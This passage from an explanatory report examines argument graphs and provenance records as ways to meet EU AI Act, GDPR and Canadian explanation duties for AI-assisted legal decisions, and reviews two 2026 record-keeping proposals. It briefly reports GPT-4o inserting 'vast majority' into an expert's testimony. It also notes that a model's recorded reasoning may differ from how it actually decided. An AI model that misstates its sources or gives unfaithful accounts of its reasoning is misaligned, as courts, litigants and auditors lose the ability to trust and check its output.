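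Prajescu and Confalonieri's opening example shows why data records matter. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to find fraud in childcare benefits, and it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. An argument graph for one family's case might have contained plausible reasons for suspicion without revealing that difference.

### When the duties apply

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delays the logging and oversight rules for AI systems used in courts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the start date moving from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

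The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay applies only to Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended list of starting dates, which has no separate date for Article 86. On its face, then, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date, and Prajescu and Confalonieri's date of 2 August 2027 is wrong.

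The Article 86 right to an explanation may have little practical effect for now. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those delayed until December 2027. Read literally, the European Union's amendment also exempts operators of high-risk systems in use before that date from almost all of the Act, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterward. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. Every court system running today would fall under this exemption, so a litigant who asked for an Article 86 explanation now might well be refused. The GDPR duty is already in force. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too, but White & Case reported in August 2026 that these were still under negotiation.

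### Canada's directive, and the duties side by side

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers administrative decisions by federal departments, such as decisions on benefits, but not court judgments. Departments must give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made, and tell them how to challenge it. The requirements get stricter as a decision's possible impact grows. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a human must make the final decision.

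| Duty | What a graph could supply | What else is needed | Does it depend on faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain the logic | The rules and facts behind the result, and what would change it | A record of which personal data the system used | Yes |
| GDPR: allow a challenge | A particular premise or step to attack | An official who can change the decision | Partly; refuting a reason that the system never used may change nothing |
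| AI Act: keep logs | Almost nothing | Automatic, dated records of the system's operation | No |
| AI Act: human oversight | A way to find errors before deciding | Training, the power to override, and a record of what the person did | Partly; the overseer needs to know how the system behaves |
| AI Act: explain the decision | Its main elements | An account of how the official used the output | Yes, for the system's role |
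| Canada: explain how and why | Mostly the "why" | Records of the data and the process | Yes, for the "how" |

Argumentation therefore suits the duties to give reasons and hear objections, as Prajescu and Confalonieri argue. But they go too far in calling it ideal for complying with both EU laws, because several of the duties concern what people and machines did rather than which arguments support the result.

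### Linking every claim to evidence and a history

Two proposals from 2026 would add the missing records. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, describes a system in which a language model can draft an argument graph but can't put it on the official record. It works as follows:

1. The system organizes the facts of the case and retrieves documents that may support a claim.
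2. A language model drafts claims, rules, assumptions and inferences in a fixed format, with references to the retrieved evidence.
3. Ordinary software checks the draft against a list of constraints.
4. If the draft fails, the software reports which constraints it broke, and a person or the model repairs it.
5. If it passes, the system stores the graph with a record of how it was made.

The software in step 3 checks that every claim either has evidence or is marked as an assumption for a human to approve. It also checks that the evidence comes from an approved source, that no required step is missing, and that the graph explicitly shows direct conflicts as attacks. Each node written by the model must have a history that records the model version, prompt version, documents retrieved and any human edits. This history follows W3C PROV, a web standard for recording which inputs, activities and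 people produced something.

Such a system would catch some of language models' errors. An invented precedent wouldn't be in the approved collection, so a claim that relied on it would fail. The rule that buyers become owners, which has no source in the bicycle graph, would need a supporting statute or a visible label marking it as an assumption.

The software checks that each claim links to evidence, but not that the evidence supports the claim, so Moghaddam's guarantee that unsupported claims "cannot enter" the stored record is narrower than it sounds. When GPT-4o added "vast majority" to an expert's testimony, a link to the real testimony would have satisfied the check, and so would a link to a real but irrelevant case. Like Walton's critical questions, the check for missing steps detects only the kinds of gap that someone specified in advance.

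*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), which is unrelated to Kim and Yang's TRACE, applies a similar idea to AI agents in general. An agent may not store a memory or carry out a plan without a record. Each record states a claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence and warrants, the tests it passed or failed, what is still missing, and a verdict. Corrections add to the record and never overwrite it.

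In one example, a program plans a flood rescue and predicts success with high confidence, although its own scores show that the prediction has little support. The record puts the plan on hold, a drone checks the conditions, and the program changes part of the route. A court could apply the same rule to edits to a general argument graph, so that nobody could change how the system treats buyers without recording a reason and their name.

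Nobody has yet shown that either proposal works in practice. Moghaddam argues from the design and a few worked examples. Chang and Chang call the flood story illustrative and leave a full evaluation to future work. They compare their record to a flight recorder, which records a flight but doesn't control it. Neither paper measures how many bad claims get through, what resources the record-keeping takes, or whether an auditor with these records finds more errors than one without them.

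The records make it easier to test whether a graph is faithful, but they don't guarantee that it is. They can show that a certain model wrote a node after reading certain documents, though the model may have reached its answer some other way. A regulator who has the exact prompt, documents and model version could rerun the case with the order of the parties' arguments reversed, provided the supplier has kept the old model available.
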